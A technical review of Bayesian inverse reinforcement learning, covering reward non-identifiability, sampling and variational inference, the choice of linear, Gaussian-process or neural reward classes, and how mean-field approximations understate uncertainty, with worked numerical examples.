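# Variational inference over reward functions with neural networks: what flexible posteriors gain and what black-box rewards risk

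## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is a distribution

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998. Control theorists had studied essentially the same question as "inverse optimal control" since 1964, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026).

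Biologists use IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where showing good behaviour is much easier than writing a formula for it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard for success depends on the use. A wrong reward is good enough for copying the demonstrator if it produces the right behaviour, but finding out what the demonstrator values requires the right reward.

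Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one estimate. Early methods worked on small problems with simple rewards. Since 2021, researchers have combined neural networks with variational inference, which approximates distributions by optimisation, to apply Bayesian IRL to medical data and Atari games. A neural network can represent almost any reward, but it is very hard to interpret.

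### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

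An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects the discounted total

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to this total. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ],

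where the expectation runs over the next state s'. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow. The equation has exactly one solution for each reward function. To find it, a planner can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side over and over, since each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. That is quick for a hundred states. For a problem with camera images as states it means training a large network, often for hours. The opposite direction is much cheaper: anyone who already has Q* can get R from the same equation by one subtraction.

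Papers differ in whether the reward depends only on the state or also on the next state. In a fixed environment, averaging R(s,a,s') over the next state gives an R(s,a) with the same Q*, so using R(s,a) loses nothing. Skalse and Abate add that the two forms are equivalent only for that environment's transition probabilities.

### From observed choices to a reward

In IRL, the reward is missing from this list, and we have instead a record of the expert's behaviour as pairs (s₁,a₁), (s₂,a₂) and so on. Inferring R from this record requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's choices depend on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert always acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000) started from this assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the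 reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Assuming optimality also means that a single mistake by the expert rules out the true reward, because the mistaken action has probability zero under it.

Most Bayesian work therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but not always:

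P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ over a' of exp(β Q*(s,a'))

β measures how reliably the expert chooses the best action. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach optimal ones. Given two actions whose values differ by 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Only the product of β and Q* enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The size of the rewards is therefore meaningful only if we fix either β or the reward scale, or put a prior on one of them.

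People depart from this model in several ways. They discount the future in ways that a constant γ does not capture, and they often avoid risk where the model assumes indifference. Skalse and Abate studied the effect of such mismatches and found that the common models are robust to some errors and very sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A posterior over rewards accounts for this risk only if the modeller includes the doubtful quantity as another unknown.

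### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose now that the model is exactly right and the expert demonstrates forever. The reward is still not determined. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

This is potential-based reward shaping, with Φ as the potential. Its effect on the optimal action values is a shift by −Φ(s), the same for every action in the state. To check, put Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) into the Bellman equation for R'. The right-hand side becomes

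R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ] − γE[Φ(s')].

The two terms in E[Φ(s')] cancel, leaving Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Since the equation has only one solution, this is the optimal Q-function for R'. In the Boltzmann formula, the shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. An expert with reward R' therefore chooses every action with the same probability as an expert with reward R.

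For example, let Φ be 10 in one state and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward adds 9 for entering the state and subtracts 10 for leaving it on the next step. Discounted by one step, the penalty is also 9, so the two cancel and the detour gains nothing. But someone reading the shaped reward will see a large bonus for reaching a state that the expert does not care about.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that it is the only additive bonus that does so in every environment. Porteus had a similar result in 1975, according to the online notes *Reward Shaping*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that a Boltzmann-rational expert's complete policy determines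 the reward except for shaping and one other change, which moves reward between possible next states without changing its average. That other change has no effect on rewards of the form R(s,a), so shaping is the only ambiguity for them.

Counting the unknowns confirms this. With N states and k actions, the reward has Nk unknown numbers. Knowing the choice probabilities exactly gives k − 1 independent ratios in each state, or N(k − 1) in all. The remaining N unknowns are the values of Φ. This ambiguity is called non-identifiability. Unlike the uncertainty from a small sample, it does not shrink with more demonstrations in the same environment.

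Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because every candidate reward leads to the same optimal policies. This guarantee no longer holds in a new environment, for example when a reward learned in a simulator is used on a real robot. The shaping term contains the expected value of Φ(s') under the old transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the cancellation fails and leaves an error of γ times the difference between the old and new expectations of Φ(s'). This error can differ between actions, and it can be arbitrarily large because Φ is arbitrary.

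### A distribution over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued for inferring a distribution over reward functions, using a four-state problem as an example. The expert's policy keeps returning to s₁, where its action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain this behaviour, so a method that returns a single answer has to choose among them using something other than the data.

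Their scheme starts from a prior p(R), a distribution over reward functions that expresses what one believes before seeing any behaviour. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. The observed choices are then independent given the reward, and the likelihood of the whole record D is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its state–action pairs. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior,

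p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, but strictly it changes with R because it contains the action values. Later researchers, including Bajgar and colleagues, write it out in full.

The prior matters more here than in most Bayesian problems, where enough data will usually outweigh it. In IRL, the data give no information about the N directions of shaping, so the prior's effect on them remains however much data is collected. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for complete ignorance, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior where a few goal states stand out from the rest. For dungeon games, in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they borrowed a prior from the physics of magnets that ties neighbours together. Their rewards depended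 only on the state. This restriction removes much of the freedom to shape, but not all of it, because adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the expert's choices.

The posterior has no convenient formula, and p(D) is an integral over all possible rewards. Sampling avoids computing this integral, because a random walk through the space of rewards needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, and p(D) cancels in that ratio. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, lays a grid over the space of reward vectors. At each step, it proposes a neighbouring grid point at random and checks whether the current optimal policy is still optimal for the proposed reward. If not, it repairs the policy with a few steps of planning. It then moves to the proposed point with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds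 1. After enough steps, the points it visits are approximately samples from the posterior.

For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir proved a bound on the number of steps needed that grows with the square of the number of states, N, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition makes the problem easier than the one a user is likely to have, because with β fixed the Boltzmann likelihood becomes nearly flat as the rewards shrink. They thought the condition harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but scaling does change the likelihood. On random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, the method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

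### Ten choices between two actions

An example with one state and two actions, a and b, shows most of this. The episode ends after one action, so each action's value is its reward. R(a) and R(b) have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1. The expert picks a 8 times in 10.

Write d for the difference R(a) − R(b). The Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

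and nothing but d appears in it. The prior variance of d is 1 + 1 = 2, so up to a constant the log of the posterior is

8 log P(a) + 2 log(1 − P(a)) − d²/4.

The slope of the log posterior is 8 − 10P(a) − d/2, which is zero near d = 1.08, where P(a) is about 0.75. The data alone would put the peak at log(8/2), or 1.39, and the prior moves it towards zero. The curvature at the peak is 10 × P(a) × (1 − P(a)) + 1/2, or about 2.4, and its reciprocal approximates the variance as 0.42. Exact integration gives a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.45, because the posterior is slightly skewed to the right. The ten choices therefore reduce the variance of the difference to less than a quarter of its prior value of 2.

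The sum R(a) + R(b) also has a prior variance of 2. It is independent of d under the prior, and the likelihood does not depend on it, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the expert had chosen a 80 times in 100, the posterior for d would peak near 1.34 with a variance of about 0.06, but the variance of the sum would still be 2. Adding the same constant to both rewards is a simple case of shaping, and we cannot detect it from any record of choices.

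The variance of R(a) is a quarter of the variance of the sum plus a quarter of the variance of the difference, which is (2 + 0.42)/4, or about 0.6. It can never fall below 0.5, however many choices the expert makes. The two rewards were independent before the data but now have a correlation near 0.65, so if R(a) is higher than expected, R(b) probably is too. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this correlation because it treats all unknowns as independent.

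### Three obstacles to larger problems

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) attributed this approach's limited use on realistic problems to three obstacles.

The early methods assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of given features of the state. PolicyWalk's table, with a free number for each state, is the special case in which every state has its own feature. Somebody has to design the features, and a linear reward cannot represent a nonlinear combination of them unless that combination is included as a feature. However, a person can read off each weight in a linear reward, which will matter later.

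The proofs for PolicyWalk also assume a finite number of states, and the bound on the sampler's running time grows with the square of that number. A patient described by 20 measurements, each divided into 10 levels, can be in any of 10²⁰ states. The bound still holds at that size, but nobody could run the sampler for that long. For continuous states, the bound does not apply.

Chan and van der Schaar consider planning the most important obstacle. Each proposed reward has its own Q*, which the sampler must compute before it can evaluate the likelihood. PolicyWalk's repairs limit this computation when the action values fit in a small table. When only a deep network can approximate them, each evaluation requires a training run that can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands of evaluations.

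Sampling methods still have these limits. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents a sampler that handles demonstrations from several experts with different preferences and infers how many kinds of expert there are. It still uses a linear reward with 16 features and a grid of 100 states, and it runs 100 Bellman updates for each set of action values. Planning at that scale is fast enough that a run of 500 sweeps with two kinds of expert took 134 seconds.

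### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation. One chooses a variational family, a set of distributions q(R) that are easy to work with, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(R) − log p(R) ],

where E_q means the average over rewards drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. From a normal distribution with variance 1 to one with variance 4 and the same mean it is 0.32; in the other direction it is 0.81. Variational inference puts the approximation first, as in the formula. The penalty is then severe when q places probability where the posterior has almost none, and mild when q misses part of the posterior, so the fitted distribution tends to come out too narrow.

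The divergence from the posterior looks impossible to compute, since the posterior contains the unknown p(D). Writing the posterior out with Bayes' theorem solves the problem:

KL(q ‖ p(R|D)) = E_q[ log q(R) − log p(D|R) − log p(R) + log p(D) ]

= log p(D) − ( E_q[log p(D|R)] − KL(q ‖ p(R)) ).

The quantity in the large brackets is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(D), the log of the "evidence", hence the name. Because log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO therefore finds the member of the family closest to the posterior without calculating p(D). The ELBO's first term is larger when q puts more probability on rewards that make the observed behaviour likely, and its second term subtracts a penalty for moving away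 from the prior.

For the difference d in the two-action example, the best Gaussian has a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.44, while the exact posterior has a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.45. The Gaussian's ELBO is less than 0.01 below the log evidence of −6.14. We should not expect a fit this good in general, because this example has only one unknown that matters and a posterior with one peak.

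With many states, fitting a separate mean and variance for every reward would again make the problem too large. Chan and van der Schaar instead train a neural network that takes a state as input and returns the mean and variance of the reward there. This is called amortised inference because one set of network weights replaces a separate fit for each state, which spreads the training computation over all of them. The network also returns a mean and variance for states that no demonstration visited, but their reliability depends on how the network happens to generalise.

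Amortising deals with the number of states, and a neural network removes the need for hand-made reward features, but neither removes the need for planning. Computing E_q[log p(D|R)] still requires Q* for every reward drawn from q, and gradient-based training also requires the derivative of Q* with respect to the reward, which means differentiating through the entire planning computation. Chan and van der Schaar judged this impractical. Their method, AVRIL, trains a second network for the action values alongside the reward network, so that no step has to solve the planning problem in full.

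## Choosing the class of reward functions: linear, Gaussian process or neural network

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability only among the rewards that the prior allows. If the expert's true reward lies outside the chosen class, more demonstrations will make the posterior concentrate on the closest substitute inside the class, often with a very small variance. So the choice of class comes before the choice of how to approximate the posterior.

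### A linear reward and two drugs

Written out, a linear reward is

R(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …,

where each x is a feature, such as the distance to the nearest car, and each w is an unknown weight. There are as many unknowns as features, however many states there are, so a few demonstrations can go a long way. The same weights also give a reward for any new environment that has the same features.

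A linear reward cannot capture interactions between its features. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs, A or B, but the two cancel each other out. The reward is 1 if the patient gets exactly one drug and 0 for none or both. Giving A then adds 1 if B is absent and subtracts 1 if B is present. A linear reward has a single weight for A that must cover both cases, so if they are equally common, the best weight is zero, and the same is true for B.

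Suppose an expert with β = 1 chooses between two of the four possible treatments, with all six pairs equally frequent and each choice ending the episode. The expert picks one drug over none 73% of the time, and one drug over both 73% of the time. The first preference pushes the weights up and the second pushes them down by the same amount, so the likelihood peaks with both weights at zero. The posterior still narrows as choices accumulate. Each choice between options that differ in drug A adds about 1/4 to the precision of A's weight (the reciprocal of its variance), and four of the six pairs differ in this way. Starting from standard normal priors, the standard deviation of each weight falls to about 0.1 after 600 choices and about 0.01 after 60,000. The posterior then puts almost all its probability on weights near zero, where neither drug has much effect on the reward. It predicts an even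 split between one drug and none, although the expert picks the drug 73% of the time.

Adding a third feature, x₃ = x₁x₂, fixes this. It is 1 only when the patient gets both drugs. The reward is then exactly linear in the three features, with weights 1, 1 and −2. Whether a reward is linear therefore depends on which features are supplied. Every possible product could be included, but 20 binary features have more than a million products, each with its own weight to learn. The variance of the weights also does not account for uncertainty about whether the list of features is complete.

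Linear rewards remain in use partly because people can read the weights, which is why Chan and van der Schaar also fitted a linear version of AVRIL.

### Gaussian processes

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel sets the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x'. Their basic kernel is

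k(x, x') = v exp( −½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x'ₖ)² ),

where v is the overall variance. States with similar features get similar rewards, and λₖ determines how quickly the similarity fades as feature k changes. A feature with λₖ = 0 has no effect at all. The method learns the λs from the demonstrations, so it also estimates which features matter. With large enough λs, the four treatments in the drug example would have nearly independent rewards, and nobody would have to think of the product.

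Ordinary Gaussian process regression starts from observed outputs, but nobody observes the expert's rewards. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the rewards at a chosen set of states, the inducing points, as unknowns. The Gaussian process interpolates from these to every other state, and a planner computes how likely the demonstrations are under the resulting rewards. An optimiser adjusts the rewards at the inducing points and the λs together. They assume the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, which is closely related to the Boltzmann model and makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

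The main test, objectworld, is a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Cells within three steps of one colour have a negative reward, unless they are also within two steps of another colour, which makes the reward positive. All other cells have a reward of zero. From 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more data but still performed worse.

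Levine and colleagues also used a driving simulator, where the expert drove as fast as possible but stayed below twice the speed of traffic near police vehicles. With discrete features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the highways where it had learned the reward, but much better on new ones. A reward built on the wrong features can still work where they happen to coincide with the right ones. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are already known.

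The drawback of a Gaussian process is computation. Each optimisation step has to build and invert a matrix with one row and one column per inducing point, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points. Levine and colleagues kept that number down by using the states in the demonstrations and some random extra states. Two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions, but a reward that varies a lot needs many more.

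A Gaussian process also gives a variance for the reward at every state, but this method doesn't use it. To make the likelihood tractable, Levine and colleagues set the variance between inducing points to zero, and for new environments they used only the mean. They left it to future work to use the variance for cautious policies or for requesting more demonstrations.

### Neural networks

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network as the reward function. At each training step, the network computes a reward for every state, and the method must still run a planner to find the corresponding maximum-entropy policy. It then calculates how often that policy would visit each state and subtracts these frequencies from the expert's. The difference for each state is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that state's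 reward, so the reward should go up if the expert visits the state more often than the current policy does. Backpropagation turns these derivatives into changes to the network's weights.

On objectworld, with 30% random actions in the demonstrations, the network matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations to do so. It was also slightly more prone to overfitting when the researchers added irrelevant features.

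A harder test, binaryworld, gave a different result. Each cell of the grid is randomly red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. With these rewards set to +1 and −1, the best linear fit subtracts about 0.11 for each blue cell and explains about 5% of the variance. It therefore gives the highest reward to a neighbourhood with no blue cells, whose true reward is zero.

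The Gaussian process struggled too. Two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each can differ in eight of their nine cells, while changing one cell can turn a four into a five and flip the sign of the reward. A kernel that ties similar features to similar rewards is a poor assumption here, so the method has to see a large part of the 512 possible neighbourhoods. Its reward map came out too smooth, and it was wrong for neighbourhoods that had not appeared in the demonstrations. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. (Two hand-made features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", would have made the problem linear.)

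Wulfmeier and colleagues then removed the hand-made features. They gave a five-layer network only the objects or colour at each cell and let its first two layers learn to combine neighbouring cells. With enough extra demonstrations, it approached the performance of the version with ideal features.

Training searches for the single most probable set of weights, with a penalty on large weights acting as the prior, so the method does not produce a distribution over reward functions. Another network might fit the demonstrations equally well and give quite different rewards elsewhere, and the method cannot detect this.

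### Between and beyond the visited states

A table of rewards like PolicyWalk's needs no choice of features, but with continuous states it would need infinitely many entries. A car's exact position and speed almost never repeat, so hardly any entry would ever be visited. Rounding the measurements would still leave a huge number of states, as in the patient example in the previous section.

A network has a fixed number of weights, and each affects the reward at many states, so training on one state changes the reward at others. In binaryworld, this gave the right answers for neighbourhoods the network had never seen. But the demonstrations can't correct the reward at states they give no information about. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a common type of network made of linear pieces, whose output continues in a straight line far enough from the data. If the demonstrated speeds run from 20 to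 30 metres per second and the fitted reward rises over that range, it may well keep rising at 60.

A Gaussian process with the kernel above, by contrast, returns to its prior mean and variance far from all the data. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, name this as a main reason for using Gaussian processes where safety matters, and note that approximate Bayesian neural networks tend to be too certain in such regions. Bajgar and colleagues likewise warn that their network's posterior is trained only where there are data. They recommend adding states from outside the expert's demonstrations, for example from trial runs of the learned policy.

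### A Bayesian linear layer on learned features

A compromise is to learn the features with a neural network, make the reward linear in them, and infer a posterior over the linear weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) does this for Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to turn four consecutive frames into 64 numbers, φ(s). It then freezes the network and uses the reward R(s) = w·φ(s), so the posterior covers only the 64 weights in w.

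That alone would not remove the planning step, because the Boltzmann likelihood still requires Q* for every proposed w. Brown and colleagues use rankings of recorded games instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that game j ranks above game i is

P(j above i) = exp(βR(j)) / ( exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)) ),

where R(i) is the total reward over game i. Both games have already happened, so their totals are plain sums and there is nothing to plan. Because the reward is linear, the total is w·Φᵢ, where Φᵢ is the sum of φ(s) over the game. The program computes each Φᵢ once and stores it. After that, testing a new w takes 64 multiplications per game.

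With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training on a graphics card for one sample. For the experiments, Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 samples, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, because neighbouring samples in such a chain are very similar. Policies trained on the inferred rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout they averaged about 390 points, against 32 for the best demonstration.

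The speed depends on having rankings, and Chan and van der Schaar object that rankings are often unavailable. Hospital records, for example, show what doctors did but don't rank one course of treatment above another. A small set of ranked demonstrations can also be less informative than the same number of optimal ones. On small grids with four features, Brown and colleagues compared ranked random behaviour with optimal demonstrations given to standard Bayesian IRL. With 30 demonstrations, both methods had an average policy loss of 0.006. With two, the loss was 1.78 for ranked behaviour and 0.04 for optimal demonstrations, since two ranked demonstrations provide only one comparison.

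Evaluating a policy under the whole posterior also takes little compute when the reward is linear. One averages Φ over some games played by the policy and multiplies the result by each sampled w. Brown and colleagues used this to test a policy that never does anything, which survives for almost 100,000 steps in some games without scoring. In Beam Rider its mean predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best of four partially trained policies. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, against 31.5 for that trained policy, so the posterior revealed the risk. The posterior did not reveal the risk in Seaquest, where the idle policy had a mean of 2,472 and a 5th percentile of 843, while none of the trained policies had a mean above 56.

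Adding a single ranked demonstration of idling and rerunning the sampler lowered the Seaquest mean to −322. Since the rerun changed only w, the 64 features must already have distinguished idling from playing. The posterior over w was too narrow, or in the wrong place. The prior may have contributed, because it required even the worst demonstration to have a non-negative total reward, which favours functions that give positive reward for survival.

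### What frozen features leave out

Resampling w cannot make up for a missing feature. In the two-drug example, suppose the demonstrations include patients on one drug or none, but never both. A network can fit these perfectly with the single feature φ = x₁ + x₂, the number of drugs. The last layer then learns a weight near 1, say with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a patient on both drugs, it predicts a reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true reward is 0. A linear model with the product x₁x₂ among its features would also predict about 2, but the data do not constrain the product's weight. With a standard normal prior on that weight, the prediction's standard deviation would be about 1, so the true reward would be two standard deviations away instead of twenty.

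Thakur and colleagues show that this is the usual outcome of standard training. They study ordinary regression, where the same construction is called the neural linear model. The variance of its prediction is φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), where Σ is the posterior covariance of the last layer's weights. Predictions sampled from the posterior can therefore differ only by linear combinations of the features. A feature that varies only where there are no data does not improve the fit, and the usual penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to learn it. The resulting models were nearly as certain in gaps between the data as at the data. Without the penalty, useful features appeared in some training runs, but only by chance. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, had already found that the training objective does not favor such features.

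The usual check on held-out data may not reveal the problem. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, two models had nearly the same test likelihood, although only one gave uncertain predictions in the gap in the training data. To fix this, they train several extra linear predictors on the shared features, with an objective that favours disagreement between the predictors away from the data. This forces the network to keep features that vary there.

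Bayesian REX tries to get richer features by training its network on extra tasks as well as on rankings. The network also predicts the action and the time between two frames, predicts the next features, and reconstructs the image. The effect varies by game. In Beam Rider, policies scored below 200 with features from the extra tasks alone, roughly 3,800 to 4,300 with features from rankings alone, and 5,500 to 5,900 with both. In Space Invaders, rankings alone did best. The posterior captures none of this variation because it takes one set of features as given and covers only the 64 weights applied to them, not the more than 100,000 weights in the network below. Brown and colleagues say that their safety bounds assume good pre-training, and they leave open how to detect a missing feature.

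The same design is now common for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) puts a Gaussian posterior on a final layer of about 512 parameters and freezes the language model below it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such a linear layer with three alternatives, using a score that rewards confident correct judgements and penalises confident wrong ones. The linear layer did best in most settings, though not on every dataset. On a general-purpose language model, it did worse than methods that adapt the network itself, but it improved greatly on a model already tuned with about 26 million preference pairs. A linear layer seems to be a good choice when the network below it has already learned the right features, which is also when Levine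 and colleagues expected linear rewards to be enough.

| Class of rewards | States handled | Features needed | Uncertainty available | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any that the features describe | A complete hand-made list, including interactions | Posterior over the weights, none about missing features | Every weight |
| Gaussian process | Any that the features describe; cost grows with the cube of the inducing points | Hand-made, with a suitable measure of similarity | Variance at every state, high far from the data | Which features matter, but not how |
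| Neural network | Any, including images | None by hand | None from ordinary training; a distribution takes further approximation | Only by trying inputs |
| Linear layer on learned features | Any, including images | None by hand, but good pre-training | Posterior over the last layer only | The weights, but not what the features mean |

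## Choosing the distribution over rewards

The word "flexible" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe the reward function, as when a neural network fits a reward that no weighted sum of the given features could. It can also describe the distribution around that function: which rewards are uncertain, which of them would be wrong together, and whether several different explanations can each keep some probability. Chan and van der Schaar mean the first when they say AVRIL works with an "arbitrarily flexible class of functions". Their network can represent almost any mean reward, but around that mean each state has a Gaussian of its own, with no correlation to any other state. (They add that a richer distribution could take its place.)

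A linear reward with a full Gaussian posterior over its weights is the reverse case. Its mean can only be a weighted sum of features, but its posterior can capture correlations between the rewards of different states, because changing one weight changes the reward of every state that has the corresponding feature. If the weights have covariance Σ, the rewards of states s and s' have covariance x(s)ᵀΣx(s'), where x(s) is the feature vector of s.

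A sample from the linear posterior is a reward function that an expert could have. With independent Gaussians, a sample is the fitted mean plus separate noise at every state, so two patients with temperatures of 37.0 and 37.1 degrees could get rewards of 2 and −1.

### What independence does to the two-action example

For the expert who chose a in 8 of 10 choices, the Gaussian approximation from the first section gives each reward a posterior variance of 0.60 and the two rewards a covariance of 0.40. The inverse of this covariance matrix, the precision matrix Λ, is easier to interpret. Its diagonal entries are 2.89 and its off-diagonal entries are −1.89. The prior contributes 1 to each diagonal entry, and the ten choices contribute the remaining 10 × P(a) × (1 − P(a)), or 1.89.

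Now let q be a mean-field Gaussian with the correct means and variances v₁ and v₂. Its divergence from the posterior is

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ ( Λ₁₁v₁ + Λ₂₂v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂ ) + constant.

The off-diagonal entries of Λ do not appear because they multiply the covariance of the two rewards under q, which is zero. The derivative with respect to v₁ is ½(Λ₁₁ − 1/v₁), which is zero at v₁ = 1/Λ₁₁ = 1/2.89 ≈ 0.35.

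So the fit gives each reward a variance of 0.35, when the correct value is 0.60. The fitted value, 1/Λ₁₁, is the variance R(a) would have if we knew R(b), which we don't. It is too small because the choices reveal the difference between the rewards fairly well, so knowing one would reduce our uncertainty about the other a lot.

Under q, the sum and the difference of the rewards both have variance 0.69, from two variances of about 0.35 each. The true variances are 2 for the sum and 0.42 for the difference. The mean-field posterior understates the variance of the sum and of each reward, but overstates the variance of the difference, which is the only thing the expert's behaviour was informative about.

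More data makes this worse. With 80 choices of a out of 100, the mean-field variance of each reward falls to 0.057, while the true variance is 0.51. With unlimited data, the mean-field variance goes to zero, although the true variance can never fall below 0.5. The mean-field posterior then gives no sign that the rewards are non-identifiable.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that when the posterior is Gaussian, mean-field inference never overestimates a variance, and it underestimates at least one whenever any two unknowns are correlated. In their non-Gaussian examples, it underestimated the variances on average, though not for every unknown.

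One might hope to fix this with a different measure of closeness. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) instead does give the correct variance for each reward, but it requires averages over the posterior, which is the distribution we could not handle in the first place. It also makes the comparison even vaguer. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. If the unknowns are correlated, a mean-field approximation can match at most one of three things: their variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the uncertainty. For the two-action example the three choices give these variances:

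| | Exact | Matching precisions, KL(q ‖ p) | Matching the determinant | Matching variances, KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Difference | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.21 |

The ELBO may not reveal the problem. Suppose n rewards each have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. For ten rewards, the mean-field variances are 0.55 and the divergence is 0.07 per reward. For a hundred, the variances are 0.51 and the divergence is below 0.02 per reward. Margossian and Saul showed that as n grows, the divergence per reward approaches zero while every variance remains too small, by a factor that approaches two.

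### From single rewards to plans

The value of a plan is a sum of rewards, so its uncertainty depends on the covariances between them. The sum of ten independent rewards, each with variance 1, has variance 10 and standard deviation 3.2. If every pair of rewards has correlation 0.5, the 90 ordered pairs add 0.5 each, which raises the variance to 55 and the standard deviation to 7.4. A mean-field fit to these correlated rewards would give a standard deviation of 2.3, because it ignores the correlations and also underestimates each reward's variance.

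When two such plans share no states and all twenty rewards have the same correlation of 0.5, much of the uncertainty is common to both plans and cancels, so the difference in value has a standard deviation of 3.2. Treating the rewards as independent gives 4.5. An agent that assumes independence will be too confident about what a plan is worth, and may keep asking the expert which of two plans is better when it already has enough information to choose.

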